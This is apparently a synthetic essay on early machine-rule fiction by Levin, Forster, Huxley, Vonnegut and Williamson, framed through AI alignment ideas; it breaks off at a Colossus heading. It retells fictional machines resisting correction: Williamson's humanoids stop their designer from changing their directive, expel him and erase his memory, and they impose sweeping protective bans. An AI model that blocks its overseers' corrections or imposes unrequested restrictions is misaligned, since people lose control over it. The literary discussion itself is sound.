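# This Perfect Day and Other Early Fiction about Rule by Machines

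## What is This Perfect Day, and who governs its world?

*This Perfect Day* is a dystopian novel by the American writer Ira Levin, who is better known for *Rosemary's Baby* and *The Stepford Wives*. It describes a peaceful, drugged humanity that takes its orders from a central computer. Levin came late to the subject. Writers had been imagining for sixty years how people might hand their lives over to machines, or lose control of them, or only believe that they had. Seven works mark out the ground:

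- 1909: E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops", a story about people who depend on a worldwide Machine for air, food and company.
- 1932: Aldous Huxley, *Brave New World*, a novel about a world state that breeds, conditions and drugs its citizens into contentment.
- 1947: Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands", a story in which robots protect people so thoroughly that nothing remains for people to do.
- 1952: Kurt Vonnegut, *Player Piano*, a novel about an automated America where most people have no useful work.
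- 1966: D. F. Jones, *Colossus*, a novel in which an American defence computer joins its Soviet counterpart and takes control of the world.
- 1970: *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the film of Jones's novel.
- 1970: Ira Levin, *This Perfect Day*, a novel about a computer that plans every life on Earth, and about the people underneath it.

Machine rule means that a machine makes, or appears to make, the decisions that govern people's lives. The difference between making those decisions and appearing to make them is important in Levin's novel. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want, and Levin's plot depends on whose wishes the machine carries out.

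### Life in the Family

The story opens in year 141 of the Unification, the founding of a world government. That government later merged the world's supercomputers into one machine under the Swiss Alps, as the historian Ralph Raico recounts in his 1998 Mises Wire essay *This Perfect Hell*. People call the machine UniComp, or Uni. They call themselves members of the Family, and geneticists have made them nearly uniform, with tan skin and brown eyes. All boys share four first names, and all girls share four, so a nine-character code called a "nameber" distinguishes one Li or Anna from another.

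Control starts with a bracelet that carries each member's nameber and is worn on an unbreakable chain. Scanners stand at doors and wherever members collect food or goods. When a member touches the bracelet to a scanner, Uni allows or refuses the request, and the scan also gives Uni the member's location. *Big Brother, UniComp and the Circle* (Eijmael, 2022), a Leiden University thesis that quotes the novel at length, also describes the telecomp, a portable computer on which officials check a member's record.

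The bracelet also admits its wearer to the local medical centre for a monthly treatment, which Uni calculates for each person. Chip, the novel's hero, believes as a young man that the treatment consists of vaccines, enzymes, a contraceptive and sometimes a tranquillizer. A dissident named King corrects him, saying that the tranquillizer is always included, along with a drug called LPK, which "minimizes aggressiveness and also minimizes joy and perception". It also limits sexual desire to about once a week. Because the treatment combines protection from disease with drugs that suppress discontent, a member can hardly refuse the drugs without seeming to refuse the protection.

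Each member also has an adviser, something between a therapist, a confessor and a parole officer. At weekly meetings, members admit their own lapses and report other people's. Informing counts as kindness. When Chip discovers that a man named Karl has been making forbidden drawings of members without bracelets, he hesitates and then tells his adviser. "How could it be wrong to help a sick brother?" he asks himself. As Raico notes in Mises Wire, the Family has no concept of an ethical or political conflict, only of health and illness, so it treats doubt with more medicine. Earlier, when Chip is a child, his adviser prescribes an extra treatment for his worries about Uni, and his mother is relieved to hear it.

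Uni assigns members their work and homes, and decides whether and whom they marry, whether they have children, and when they die. Chip and Lilac, the woman he loves, work out that Uni compared the possible ages and chose 62 as the "optimum dying time", with trained replacements ready to step in. Other members think people naturally live to about that age. Jeff Riggenbach explains in *Ira Levin and This Perfect Day* (Mises Daily, 2010) that the average member past 62 takes more from the Family than he or she contributes. Uni poisons members through their monthly treatment, varying the date by a few months either way so that the pattern does not look too regular.

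The society Levin imagines has abolished war and hunger, along with most disease and crime, and is settling the solar system. The novelist Jo Walton, reviewing the book for Reactor, stresses that its people are "genetically and chemically really content", with none of the fear that runs through George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Because they are content, an objection to the Family has to rest on something other than misery, and Lilac bases hers on their lack of choice. When Chip remarks that earlier people gave up efficiency for freedom and "we've done the reverse", she answers that nobody now alive made that trade and that "it was done for us".

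### The islands and the programmers

Chip's grandfather, Papa Jan, helped build Uni. On a family visit, he takes Chip past the pastel display that tourists see and shows him the real machine. He asks whose computer it is, and Chip says it belongs to the whole Family. Papa Jan replies that it is therefore partly Chip's and adds, "you don't belong to it", which Chip half understands.

Years later Chip receives an anonymous note telling him he is "only partly alive". It comes from King's circle, a handful of misfits who have learned to trick Uni into reducing their doses. They try to persuade Chip that his body is his own. At first the idea seems close to nonsense to him, because he doesn't see what consent has to do with a treatment that keeps everybody well. On smaller doses he begins to feel and question more, but his new friends mostly want to smoke, joke and have sex. When Chip talks of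 fighting Uni or escaping, King tells him that this is "Uni's world" and that he should not risk the little they have.

The authorities catch the group and drug its members back into docility, except for King, who kills himself. Some years later, an earthquake delays Chip's treatment and his mind clears for the second time. He abducts Lilac and rapes her as they flee. She later comes to love him, and the narrative treats his obsession with her as part of his path to freedom. Walton, who loved the book as a child, writes in Reactor that this keeps her from recommending it wholeheartedly.

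The pair find an empty boat on a beach. Chip rightly suspects "a trick of some kind," but they sail in it anyway. They are heading for Mallorca, which its inhabitants call Liberty, one of several islands missing from the Family's maps. People there choose their own work and partners and live as long as they can, mostly in poverty. Chip gradually realises that the island is a prison. Uni lets its most resistant subjects escape to the islands, and even helps them do it, because there they cannot unsettle anyone else. His neighbours advise him to adjust. Others have set out to attack Uni before him, a dozen times by one friend's count, and none has come back.

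Chip raises money and trains a party of saboteurs. Near the end of their journey, one of them turns out to be an agent and marches the others at gunpoint into a luxurious city beneath the computer, Uni. There Chip learns that earlier saboteurs joined the government. The programmers, an undrugged elite who live under Uni, wear silk and eat well, and they recruit from the people who come to attack it. The island therefore confines most of its inhabitants while helping the regime identify a few recruits. Walton admires this logic, since drugged people make poor programmers and an attack on Uni shows that someone is alert and capable. Promoting the attackers also removes the people most likely to lead a revolt.

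Her one complaint about the design is that the programmers' leader means to abolish it. If the regime needs rebels now, she argues, it should go on needing them. The leader has an answer of sorts, since he looks forward to "a corps of ever-living programmers", who would never need replacing.

### Wei's argument

That leader is Wei Li Chun, one of the planners of the Unification. Members believe he died long ago. Their children bounce balls to a rhyme about Christ, Marx, Wood and Wei in which "All but Wei were sacrificed", not knowing that he is still alive. Surgeons have moved his head onto one youthful body after another, and no body rejects the transplant because the members of the Family are so alike.

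So Wei governs the members, though they think Uni does. Despite their title, the programmers handle administration, while Wei keeps the programming of the computer to himself.

Wei defends the arrangement to Chip over a meal. He says treatments dull the mind, so "the ultimate decisions have to be made by untreated members". When Chip asks why the Family cannot decide for itself, Wei answers that it is incapable of doing so reasonably. Untreated, he says, it is "mean and foolish and aggressive", and driven mostly by selfishness and fear. He cites the island as an example. He says geneticists will one day breed these faults out and nobody will need treatments, but until then a few capable people must choose for the rest. Karl, who made illegal art when Chip was young, has come to agree. He tells Chip that any system the Family set up for itself would be far less efficient than Uni.

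The argument has some force, because Levin makes Liberty an unpleasant place. But the island is weak evidence, since its people are exiles whom Wei's own system has confined to a poor territory, and many of them grew up without ever making a decision. A more serious problem is that Wei is as untreated as the islanders. If untreated people are too selfish and frightened to be trusted with power, he needs a reason why he is an exception, and talent is not enough, because talented people can be selfish.

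At the end of Levin's book, Chip pretends to be won over and even lets the doctors replace his one green eye with a brown one. Nine months later a new band of attackers arrives, and he takes their explosives. Wei tries to stop him and is shot in the struggle. Before he dies, Wei admits that he stayed because "there's joy in having it, in controlling, in being the only one." Chip destroys the computer and tells an angry programmer that everything else Wei had said was rationalization and self-deception. "Self-deception" is fair, since Wei may well have believed his own case for two lifetimes.

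### Computers, or the people behind them?

One reason to read the novel as a warning about computers is that no tyrant could follow every person on Earth through every door, or fit a monthly dose to each of them, without something like Uni. Wei's power extends only as far as the machine's reach and ends with the machine. Another reason is that Uni makes decisions based on efficiency routine. Chip explains the deaths at 62 by saying that Uni is "programmed for efficiency, for efficiency first, last and always", while a human official who had to pick the age and look at the people might have hesitated. Eijmael reads the book as a critique of growing dependence on computers, and finds it hard to tell by the later chapters whether people operate Uni or serve it. *This Perfect Day (Book)*, a page on Levin's official website, describes a world "dictated by a single, massive supercomputer", and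 the blog Mal Warwick on Books lists the novel under artificial intelligence.

The plot supports the other reading, that the programmers rule through Uni. Chip makes his speech about efficiency long before he meets Wei, and the word "programmed" already implies a programmer. Early on, King blames the treatments on "the Wei-worshippers who programmed Uni". Raico (1975), in the review *Levin, "This Perfect Day"*, wrote of the "misuse of computers" by a "self-appointed elite". Thomcat (2026), in a reader's review, *This Perfect Day*, agrees, remarking that Uni seemed to be leaning towards AI but that Levin gave the ultimate power to programmers instead. Walton thinks the fear behind the book is communism, and finds Uni itself "laughable", since it is a giant supercooled mainframe with no backups that loses its memory if somebody knocks out the cooling plant. Levin might have designed Uni more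 carefully if the machine had been his main worry.

The second reading is stronger, because nothing in the story depends on Uni having aims of its own. From Wei's point of view, Uni is a successfully aligned AI, since it does what he, its programmer, wants, even though this harms nearly everyone else. It also hides him. Members answer any thanks with "thank Uni", and people who credit everything to an impartial machine have nobody to resent. Even Chip, the most suspicious man in the book, plans to attack a cooling system because he does not know that a person rules. Levin therefore warns against both Uni and Wei, but he blames Wei.

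One passage complicates this. Before leaving the island, Chip agrees with a businesswoman named Julia that Uni is a monster, "at least the way it is now", and wonders whether he might change its programming instead of destroying it. If the Family ran the computer, he thinks, "it wouldn't be so bad". This turns Papa Jan's old claim of ownership into a plan. If Wei is the only problem, the plan should work, but Levin never lets anyone try it, and Chip blows Uni up. Wei's last words may explain why. Whoever reprogrammed Uni would first have to control it, and might find the same joy in controlling it that Wei did. Levin does not say this explicitly, and the explosion may also be there because the book is a thriller.

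### Reception and sources

Early opinion was divided. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1969) found the novel as "disappointingly lifeless" as the world it describes and ended with the pun "Uni-vacuous". (Kirkus dates both the review and the book to February 1969, but the book came out in 1970, so the year is probably a mistake.) The critic David Pringle, in a 1990 guide to science fiction, gave it two stars out of four, describing it as a slick and professional update of *Brave New World* that lacked originality. The novel clearly borrows from Huxley's drugged society, but Pringle's charge of unoriginality fits the treatments better than it fits the islands or the recruitment of rebels. CrimeReads' *The Freudian Gothic Fiction of Ira Levin* calls the book the one misfire among Levin's first five novels. No film-maker has adapted it.

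Raico's 1975 review reports that *This Perfect Day* became an "underground libertarian sensation" by word of mouth, and he ranked it above both Huxley and Orwell for political insight. In 1992 it won the Prometheus Hall of Fame award, according to the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Prometheus Awards* list. The society gives this prize to classic fiction about freedom, a subject it interprets broadly. Prometheus' *LFS Hall of Fame Nominees* (1992) lists Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* and John Steinbeck's *East of Eden* among Levin's competitors. Michael Grossberg's later appreciation for the society, *The rise of the Therapeutic State*, emphasizes medicine as an instrument of power, as its title suggests. Riggenbach counts the novel among the half-dozen best in the libertarian tradition but criticizes its economics in Mises Daily. Chip lists bankers and share-traders with soldiers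 and tax-gatherers as unproductive people, and Riggenbach doubts that a planned economy could last a century with no free market anywhere to copy its prices from.

It is uncertain whether Levin meant the book as a libertarian tract. Riggenbach thinks the influence of the novelist Ayn Rand is evident from the text, but the biographical evidence is thin and comes from people other than Levin. Barbara Branden, Rand's biographer, placed Levin among the accomplished adults who entered Rand's circle of friends around 1960. Nathaniel Branden, whose institute taught Rand's philosophy, told Riggenbach that Levin was never a member of the circle, though he had come to the house "once or twice" when Rand was there. In an afterword, *Stuck with Satan* (2003), Levin recalled that the idea behind *Rosemary's Baby*, a fetus as the horror in a suspense story, struck him during a lecture he was not listening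 to. No comparable statement from him about the sources of *This Perfect Day* has been found.

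## How do people lose control without a machine seizing it in Forster, Huxley and Vonnegut?

Wei took power deliberately and used a computer to hide it. In three of the earlier works, no machine seizes power and no ruler hides, yet most people have stopped running their own lives. The reasons differ from work to work, so a remedy for one of these worlds would do little for the other two.

### Dependence in "The Machine Stops"

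*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) puts humanity underground, with each person alone in a small hexagonal room. Buttons summon food, clothes, music and hot baths. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, knows several thousand people but hardly ever meets one, because she can see and hear them all through the Machine. When her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, asks her to visit, she is baffled and tells him, "But I can see you!"

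In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine works so well that people have no reason to keep up the abilities it replaces. A passenger drops his book while boarding an air-ship. The floor of his room would have lifted it back to him, but here it stays where it fell. He feels his arm muscles to find out how they have failed him, and Vashti walks over the pages. This is enfeeblement, the loss of human skill, understanding and initiative through reliance on machines. Some of it is deliberate policy, as infants who show signs of unusual strength are killed at birth on the reasoning that an athlete could never be happy in such a world.

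People in Forster's "The Machine Stops" lose understanding as well as muscle. Vashti and her friends prize ideas and distrust observation. When the authorities abolish the respirators that people need on the surface, a few lecturers complain that they have lost access to their subject, but then find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when compiled from earlier ones. One celebrated speaker recommends ideas that are "second-hand, and if possible tenth-hand". Forster's joke has a serious point, since people who learn only from one another's summaries will be slow to notice when the facts change.

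In Forster's story, people's reverence for the Machine protects it from any doubts they still have. Vashti kisses the Book of the Machine, an instruction manual, but insists that she worships nothing. Later, people pray to the Machine openly, though they avoid the word "religion" and still agree in theory that human beings made it.

A Central Committee serves as a government of sorts. It publishes the Book, refuses Kuno permission to become a father, and threatens him with Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface and, everyone believes, death. But in Forster's account the Committee only announces the great changes of the period and does not cause them. It acts under a pressure whose origin nobody knows. Each year workers understand their own duties better and their neighbours' less, and the people who understood the whole Machine have died. Vashti cannot even get the smaller bed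 she would like, because a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine.

Kuno trains his arms in secret, climbs an old ventilation shaft and reaches the open air. The Mending Apparatus, a repair system that looks like a mass of long white worms, drags him back. He believes it was hunting him, but by his own account the worms also carry down brushwood, bundles of fern and everything else that will move, which suggests they are just clearing up around a hole. Kuno tells his mother that people built the Machine to do their will and that "we cannot make it do our will now", which can be true even if the Machine has no will of its own.

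The breakdown starts with gasping noises in the music. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but learns that the Central Committee only accepts complaints through this committee. After a while she hears the gasps as part of the tune. People get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater in the same way. Then beds fail to appear all over the world, and nobody can get used to that. The committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The celebrated lecturer asks everyone to wait patiently for the Mending Apparatus to recover, and the people of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works.

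By the time the Machine fails in Forster's "The Machine Stops", it is far too late for people to learn how it works, because automatic repair had spared them the trouble. The success of automatic repair therefore contributed to the disaster as much as its failure did. Communication fails, then light and air, and the inhabitants die in the tunnels. As he dies, Kuno tells Vashti that people still live on the surface and that humanity has learnt its lesson. She is less sure, and expects that "some fool will start the Machine again". Machine rule ends only through an accident that kills nearly everybody who lived under it.

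*Against the Machine* (Mitrulescu, 2026) applies the philosopher Val Plumwood's term "backgrounding", denying or hiding a contribution on which one's life depends. The term suits a world where food and air seem to come from nowhere. Mitrulescu also describes the Machine as an oppressor that exploits nature and controls its inhabitants. Kuno describes it this way too, but the plot works just as well if the Machine has no aims and people have lost the ability to direct it.

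### What Forster owed to Butler and Wells

The idea that machines might weaken people by caring for them was nearly fifty years old when Forster used it. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace it to the English novelist Samuel Butler. In 1863 Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were developing faster than any animal, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought this might be pleasant, because machines would still need people to feed and repair them and would therefore treat people kindly. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he was more worried. He feared that if machines made the strong and the weak equally capable, natural selection would no longer favour strength, and the human body might waste away.

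Both thoughts reappear in Forster's story. Vashti has no teeth or hair and totters when she walks. Kuno says that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them, which is Butler's bargain without the reassurance. Forster named *Erewhon* as an influence in his essay "A Book That Influenced Me". Taylor and Dorin infer from the likeness that it influenced this particular story, which is a fairly safe inference.

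Forster was more direct about H. G. Wells. LitCharts' *The Machine Stops* quotes the introduction to his collected stories, where he calls this one a reaction to "one of the earlier heavens of H.G. Wells". He did not name the book, but LitCharts suggests *The Time Machine* or *A Modern Utopia* (1905), Wells's plan for a rationally organized world state. *The Time Machine* is an odd fit for a heaven, since its underground people eat the gentle people who live on the surface.

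Flaherty (2020), in an article also called *The Machine Stops*, argues that Forster's story answers Wells's *A Modern Utopia* at almost every level. Wells wanted the state to intervene in family life, supported euthanasia and provided for expelling people. Forster responds with public nurseries, a Machine that rations permission to die, and expulsion, which the story calls Homelessness. Wells expected variety and regular travel, but Forster's characters rarely travel because Pekin has become just like Shrewsbury. Flaherty believes Forster thought Wells was bad at foreseeing unintended consequences. This fits the plot, in which a system meant to remove pain and fear eventually produces a great deal of both.

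### Contentment in *Brave New World*

Ten human World Controllers, rather than a computer, govern the world state in *Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932). The nearest thing to a computer in the London hatchery, where the state breeds its citizens, is an 88-cubic-metre card index that staff use to work out how many people of each type to produce.

In Huxley's *Brave New World*, technicians grow embryos in bottles and sort them into five castes, from Alphas, who manage things, down to Epsilons, who do the simplest work. They stunt the lower castes by restricting their oxygen, and can split one egg into as many as 96 identical people. Nurses give Delta babies electric shocks for reaching towards books and flowers. Later, a recorded voice repeats slogans to children as they sleep.

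Sleep-teaching in Huxley's Brave New World can instill attitudes but cannot teach facts. An early subject woke up able to recite a sentence naming the Nile as the longest river in Africa, but couldn't answer when someone asked him which African river was the longest. A Beta child, however, can be taught to feel glad not to be an Alpha, who has to work so hard. The hatchery's Director explains that these suggestions eventually make up the adult mind too, "the mind that judges and desires and decides". Citizens therefore still make choices, but they base them on preferences that the state installed. For any dissatisfaction that remains, they can take soma, a drug that gives them a break from their feelings without a hangover.

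Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, defends all this to John, known as the Savage, who grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with a volume of Shakespeare. When the Savage asks why nobody may read *Othello*, Mond replies that nobody would understand it, because tragedy needs social instability and people now live in a stable world where they get what they want and never want what they can't get. As LitCharts' *Brave New World* observes, he freely admits that great art and deep feeling have gone, and judges happiness to be worth the loss. He adds that people chose this themselves, after a nine-year war with anthrax bombs left them willing to accept control in return for a quiet life.

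The Savage asks why the Controllers don't make everyone an Alpha. Mond says they tried it by settling 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus, and within six years the island was in civil war. When 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. This is the best evidence Mond offers, and it has the same weakness as Wei's appeal to his island. The settlers had grown up expecting other castes to do the dull work, so the experiment tested people whom the Controllers had already made unfit for equality.

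In the end the Savage stops disputing the facts. He says he wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him he is claiming "the right to be unhappy" and lists what comes with it, including disease, hunger and constant fear about tomorrow. The Savage claims them all. His reply is strong because he accepts that people are content but denies that contentment settles the question.

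The Savage's argument is weaker as a case for changing anybody else's life. Earlier he throws a hospital staff's soma ration out of a window, shouting that he will make them free whether they want it or not, and they riot. Lilac's complaint in *This Perfect Day*, that nobody now alive agreed to the trade, avoids this difficulty because it is a demand for choice, and some people might choose the drugs. The Savage eventually hangs himself. In a later foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley conceded that the book has considerable defects, including that the Savage can choose only between an insane utopia and a primitive village. He wrote that he would now add a third possibility, a community of sane people who used science for human ends.

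### Soma and Mond beside Levin's treatments and Wei

Levin's treatments resemble soma in purpose, but people experience them differently. Citizens of Huxley's world take soma when they feel like it, know it is a drug and enjoy it. Members of Levin's Family believe their doses are medicine, and the doses reduce their joy. Levin's schedule is closer to that of Huxley's Violent Passion Surrogate, a compulsory monthly treatment. The Surrogate floods the body with adrenaline to give people the physical benefits of rage and terror without the inconvenience, whereas Levin's drugs suppress aggression.

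Control also depends less on drugs in Huxley's novel than in Levin's. Bernard Marx, an Alpha who dislikes soma, repeatedly refuses it but remains a nervous conformist, because the state shaped him long before he was old enough to take it. In Levin's novel, one late treatment is enough to clear Chip's mind. Wei therefore needs a computer to keep people regularly dosed, whereas Mond can govern with a card index.

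Citizens know who Mond is, whereas Wei stays hidden. When Mond joins a group of students in the hatchery gardens, the Director introduces him by name and title. Mond will also explain the reasons for the system to a man who hates it, but he chooses his audience. He keeps the Bible locked in a safe and suppresses a biology paper because its ideas might unsettle the higher castes. He makes his full case mostly to people he is about to send away, and conditioning has left everyone else unable to take up the argument. His openness gives a critic someone to argue with, which Wei's secrecy prevents, but it gives ordinary citizens very little.

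Levin seems to have taken more from Huxley than the drugs. As a young physicist, Mond did forbidden research, and the authorities let him choose between exile on an island and training for the Controllers' Council. He later sends Bernard and another misfit, Helmholtz Watson, to islands. Huxley's 1932 novel therefore already had both the islands for awkward people and the promotion of a gifted rebel, which support David Pringle's complaint that Levin lacked originality, as well as the treatments do. Levin added deceit, since Wei's exiles and recruits, unlike Mond's, do not know what is happening to them.

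### Uselessness in *Player Piano*

Mond tells the Savage that the Controllers have thousands of plans for saving labour but don't use them, because extra leisure would make the workers miserable. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), American managers have put such plans into practice.

The novel takes place after a third world war, during which engineers learned to run factories almost without workers. A computer called EPICAC XIV, which fills part of the Carlsbad Caverns in New Mexico, decides how much of everything the country will make, how many engineers and managers it needs, and what test scores they must have. People who score too low are mostly unemployed, in the army, or in make-work crews known as the "Reeks and Wrecks", as Miller's Book Review explains. They have houses, televisions and washing machines, but no work that anyone needs them to do. In Ilium, New York, a river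 separates their homes from those of the managers.

Skilled people helped to build this system and were often proud to. Paul Proteus, who runs the Ilium factory, once helped to record on tape the hand movements of a master machinist, Rudy Hertz. The tape now runs the lathes, and Rudy spends his time in a bar. When he puts a coin in the player piano there, he tells Paul that you can almost see a ghost sitting at the keys. The novel takes its title from this instrument. Machines replace engineers too. Bud Calhoun promptly loses his job after inventing a device that can do it.

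Vonnegut got the idea for his machines while working in public relations for General Electric. He told *Playboy* in 1973 that he had seen a computer-operated milling machine there for cutting turbine blades, a job that had taken a skilled machinist a lot of expensive time. He thought it made perfect sense to let a little clicking box make the decisions, and that it was too bad for people who got their dignity from their jobs. In the same interview he said that he "cheerfully ripped off the plot of *Brave New World*", and that Huxley had taken it from Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*. The borrowing shows in the sorted population and the privileged doubter.

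Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared Vonnegut's worry about machines. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1949 letter, he warned Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, about what automatic machinery would do to factory workers. Paul mentions Wiener in *Player Piano* while explaining that machines first devalued muscle and then routine mental work, and that computers like EPICAC have begun to devalue thinking.

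Paul joins a rebel group, the Ghost Shirt Society, which makes him its figurehead. The revolt fails in most cities but briefly succeeds in Ilium, where crowds smash every machine they find, including ones the town needs. Within hours people are searching the wreckage for parts. A crowd gathers around a broken vending machine that sells Orange-O, a drink almost nobody likes, and cheers as Bud and another man get it working. Paul recognizes the other man, who was desperately unhappy when they last met and is now smiling because he is busy with the work he does best, replacing men like himself with machines.

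The ending of Vonnegut's novel follows from the rebels' grievance, though it can look like a sneer at them. They miss skilled work more than they hate machinery, and fixing a broken machine is skilled work. They also have no plan for an economy that would otherwise use their skills. Unlike the people in Forster's story, who die because nobody can repair the Machine, Vonnegut's rebels can repair their machines and enjoy doing it, so they begin to rebuild the system within a day of breaking it.

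### Are these stories about AI?

A sceptic could say that all three are stories about social order, and that only hindsight connects them with AI. This is true of Huxley's book. Its machines make no decisions, and it contains no warning about computers.

The objection is mostly right about Forster as well. Jonsson reads the story as a response to rapid industrialization and to Wells's technological optimism, and a story with that purpose doesn't need a thinking machine. The Machine does refuse Vashti's requests for euthanasia, but a fixed rule that deaths may not exceed births would produce the same answer. Forster's Machine could never judge that it was harming people, unlike the thinking machine in "The Machine" (1935), by the American writer John W. Campbell. As Taylor and Dorin describe it, Campbell's machine meets all of a people's needs until they become helpless and treat it as a god.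 It then decides that its presence is harming them and leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently.

*Player Piano* is harder to dismiss, because EPICAC XIV makes decisions that shape millions of lives, though people gave it the purpose those decisions serve, which is to deliver goods efficiently. Managers could in principle ask whether efficiency is worth the misery across the river, but few do, because their careers depend on scoring well by the existing measure. The visiting Shah of Bratpuhr wants someone to ask the computer what people are for, a question his American hosts can't readily answer and EPICAC's instructions don't cover.

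Vashti's helplessness does not depend on the Machine's intelligence, although the sceptic also assumes that this intelligence is what matters. A cleverer Machine might have run for another thousand years, but she would have been no better able to mend it when it stopped.

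## How do machines built to protect people come to rule them in Williamson and Jones?

The machines in Forster and Vonnegut supply what people need. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" and D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, designers build machines for the narrower job of keeping people safe, and put them beyond human interference so that nobody can misuse them. The machines do this job, and by the end of each story they rule the people they were built to protect.

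### Free service in "With Folded Hands"

The American magazine Astounding Science Fiction published Williamson's story in July 1947. Its main character, Underhill, sells androids in the small town of Two Rivers. These huge, clumsy household robots need slow, repeated orders to set a table, and he is behind on his bank payments. One afternoon he finds a new showroom run entirely by humanoids, small, graceful black robots from the distant planet Wing IV. A sign in the window states their Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". A single brain on Wing IV, the Central, controls all the humanoids, so whatever one learns, they all know.

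The takeover begins as a sales campaign. The humanoids offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for permanent service. When Underhill refuses, one of them tells him, "You have no choice, really." He loses his business in about a day, though no humanoid uses force. One of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid says he needn't work any more. A customer wants her money back on an android she bought a week earlier. The bank, where the humanoids have made a large deposit, refuses Underhill another loan, and the company delivering his last shipment has already signed over its truck.

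On his way home he runs a red light, and a humanoid police officer stops him. It says that driving is too dangerous for human beings, and that police will be unnecessary once everyone is "completely supervised".

The humanoids then fit Underhill's house with windows and taps that only they can work, because somebody might fall out or drown. They take away his tools, his son's football and his wife Aurora's sewing needles. They remove her novels because the characters are unhappy and in danger, and her sweets because extra weight shortens life. They offer plastic building blocks instead of wooden ones, which are too hard and might splinter. A very cautious parent might give the same reason for any one of these bans. But the Directive sets no minimum level of risk for the humanoids to act on, so they have no reason to stop.

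Underhill's daughter Gay gives up the violin although nobody has forbidden it. Her humanoid teachers play better than she ever will, and she tells her father, "It just isn't any use." The humanoids use drugs, hypnosis or brain surgery on anyone who stays unhappy.

### Why Sledge cannot stop the humanoids

In the second half of the story, which Robert Silverberg's anthology *Men and Machines* reprints, Aurora's sick old lodger, Sledge, tells Underhill that he invented the humanoids. As a physicist on Wing IV, he had published a few pages of theory that seemed harmless but contained a weapon, which scientists abroad also noticed. The war that followed probably started with a laboratory accident. It killed most of the life on the planet and destroyed Sledge's faith in human goodness.

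He wanted robots that would clear the ruins and that nobody could ever use for war or crime. Politicians and military adventurers were already asking him for unrestricted robots so they could loot other planets. So he designed the Central to defend the Prime Directive against all human meddling. He was proud to have made something "forever free from any possible choice of evil".

Years later a man fought his way into Sledge's office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids took the attacker to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, he was grinning in bed, with no memory of why he had come. Sledge then toured the planet to find out what the man had hated, and found people sitting idle in splendid houses. The humanoids had banned most active sports, and had also banned science because laboratories can produce dangerous things. They had put every means of suicide out of reach.

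Sledge tried to change the Directive so that people could risk their lives if they chose. The Central stopped him. He had ordered that no humanoid should touch him or restrict his freedom, but that order ranked below the Directive. By trying to alter the Directive, he had become "as dangerous as any man". The humanoids put him on a ship and told him never to come back.

The Central's defences could not distinguish a repentant designer from a warlord, and it is hard to see how Sledge could have made them do so. If he had kept a key for himself, somebody could have stolen it or forced him to use it, which is what he was trying to prevent. His avoidable mistake was to make the rule permanent before he had seen what life under it was like.

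After nearly fifty years on the run, Sledge builds a weapon in Underhill's garage apartment that should destroy Wing IV from more than a hundred light-years away. It fails because the humanoids have known about it all along. They learned how to shield the Central by studying the equipment of another opponent, a man who had tried to kill Sledge. They let Sledge finish his device because it will give them unlimited power, and they can now "serve men forever".

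Sledge collapses. The humanoid beside him does nothing, since his exemption forbids it to help or hinder him, and he has to give up the exemption to get treatment. By the next day he looks healthy and no longer believes that he invented anything. The humanoids say they have removed a brain tumour. Underhill knows this is a lie, but on the drive home he insists that he is perfectly happy and adds, "You won't have to operate on me."

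Readers of the magazine were used to kindly robots. As the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* points out, Isaac Asimov had set out his Three Laws of Robotics there in 1942. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Williamson kept the robots benevolent and worked out what they would have to do under such a rule if they were powerful enough to enforce it everywhere. The society gave the story its Hall of Fame award in 2018, twenty-six years after it honoured Levin's novel.

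### The bomb, the crib and the sequel

Williamson explained the story's origins to the critic Larry McCaffery in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991). He wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people fear that well-meant inventions might end in disaster. He started from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand heat, gravity and radiation that would kill a man. In his notes he described the theme as "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". Sledge's story reflects this fear twice, first when his theory destroys a planet and again when he creates the humanoids to make amends.

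The second source was more personal. McCaffery suggested that the story resembles a child's rebellion against a protective mother. Williamson agreed, but said he had noticed this only much later. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, where his mother was afraid of kidnappers, scorpions and mountain lions. His father built a crib, and she apparently kept him in it too long. He came to feel he had been the captive of "people whom I couldn't hate because I loved them".

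Williamson's account of his infancy is weak evidence about why he wrote the story forty years later, because it was shaped by family stories and two years of psychoanalysis. But it fits the humanoids' manner, which stays gentle even when one of them breaks down Sledge's door. Williamson was also fair to his mother. The floor was mud and had scorpions on it, so the crib was a sensible precaution that went on too long.

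John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, accepted the story as it was. For the sequel, he suggested that Williamson read Joseph Rhine's research at Duke University on psychic powers, which people might use to defeat the humanoids. Williamson was partly convinced that nothing could defeat them. He planned to have the humanoids acquire the powers and use them for brainwashing. He also planned to tell the ending from the viewpoint of victims who believed they were happy.

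In the published novel, *The Humanoids* (1949), a group of psychic rebels loses. Their ally, the physicist Clay Forester, wakes after thirty years in the humanoids' care and sees no reason to resist. Williamson told McCaffery that the ending was "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", and that no two of some fifty newspaper reviews gave the same interpretation. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing a later edition that contains both works, describes the novel as the more hopeful of the two. That reading depends largely on trusting Forester's contentment, which the scene of Sledge in his hospital bed gives readers reason to doubt.

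### How Colossus takes control

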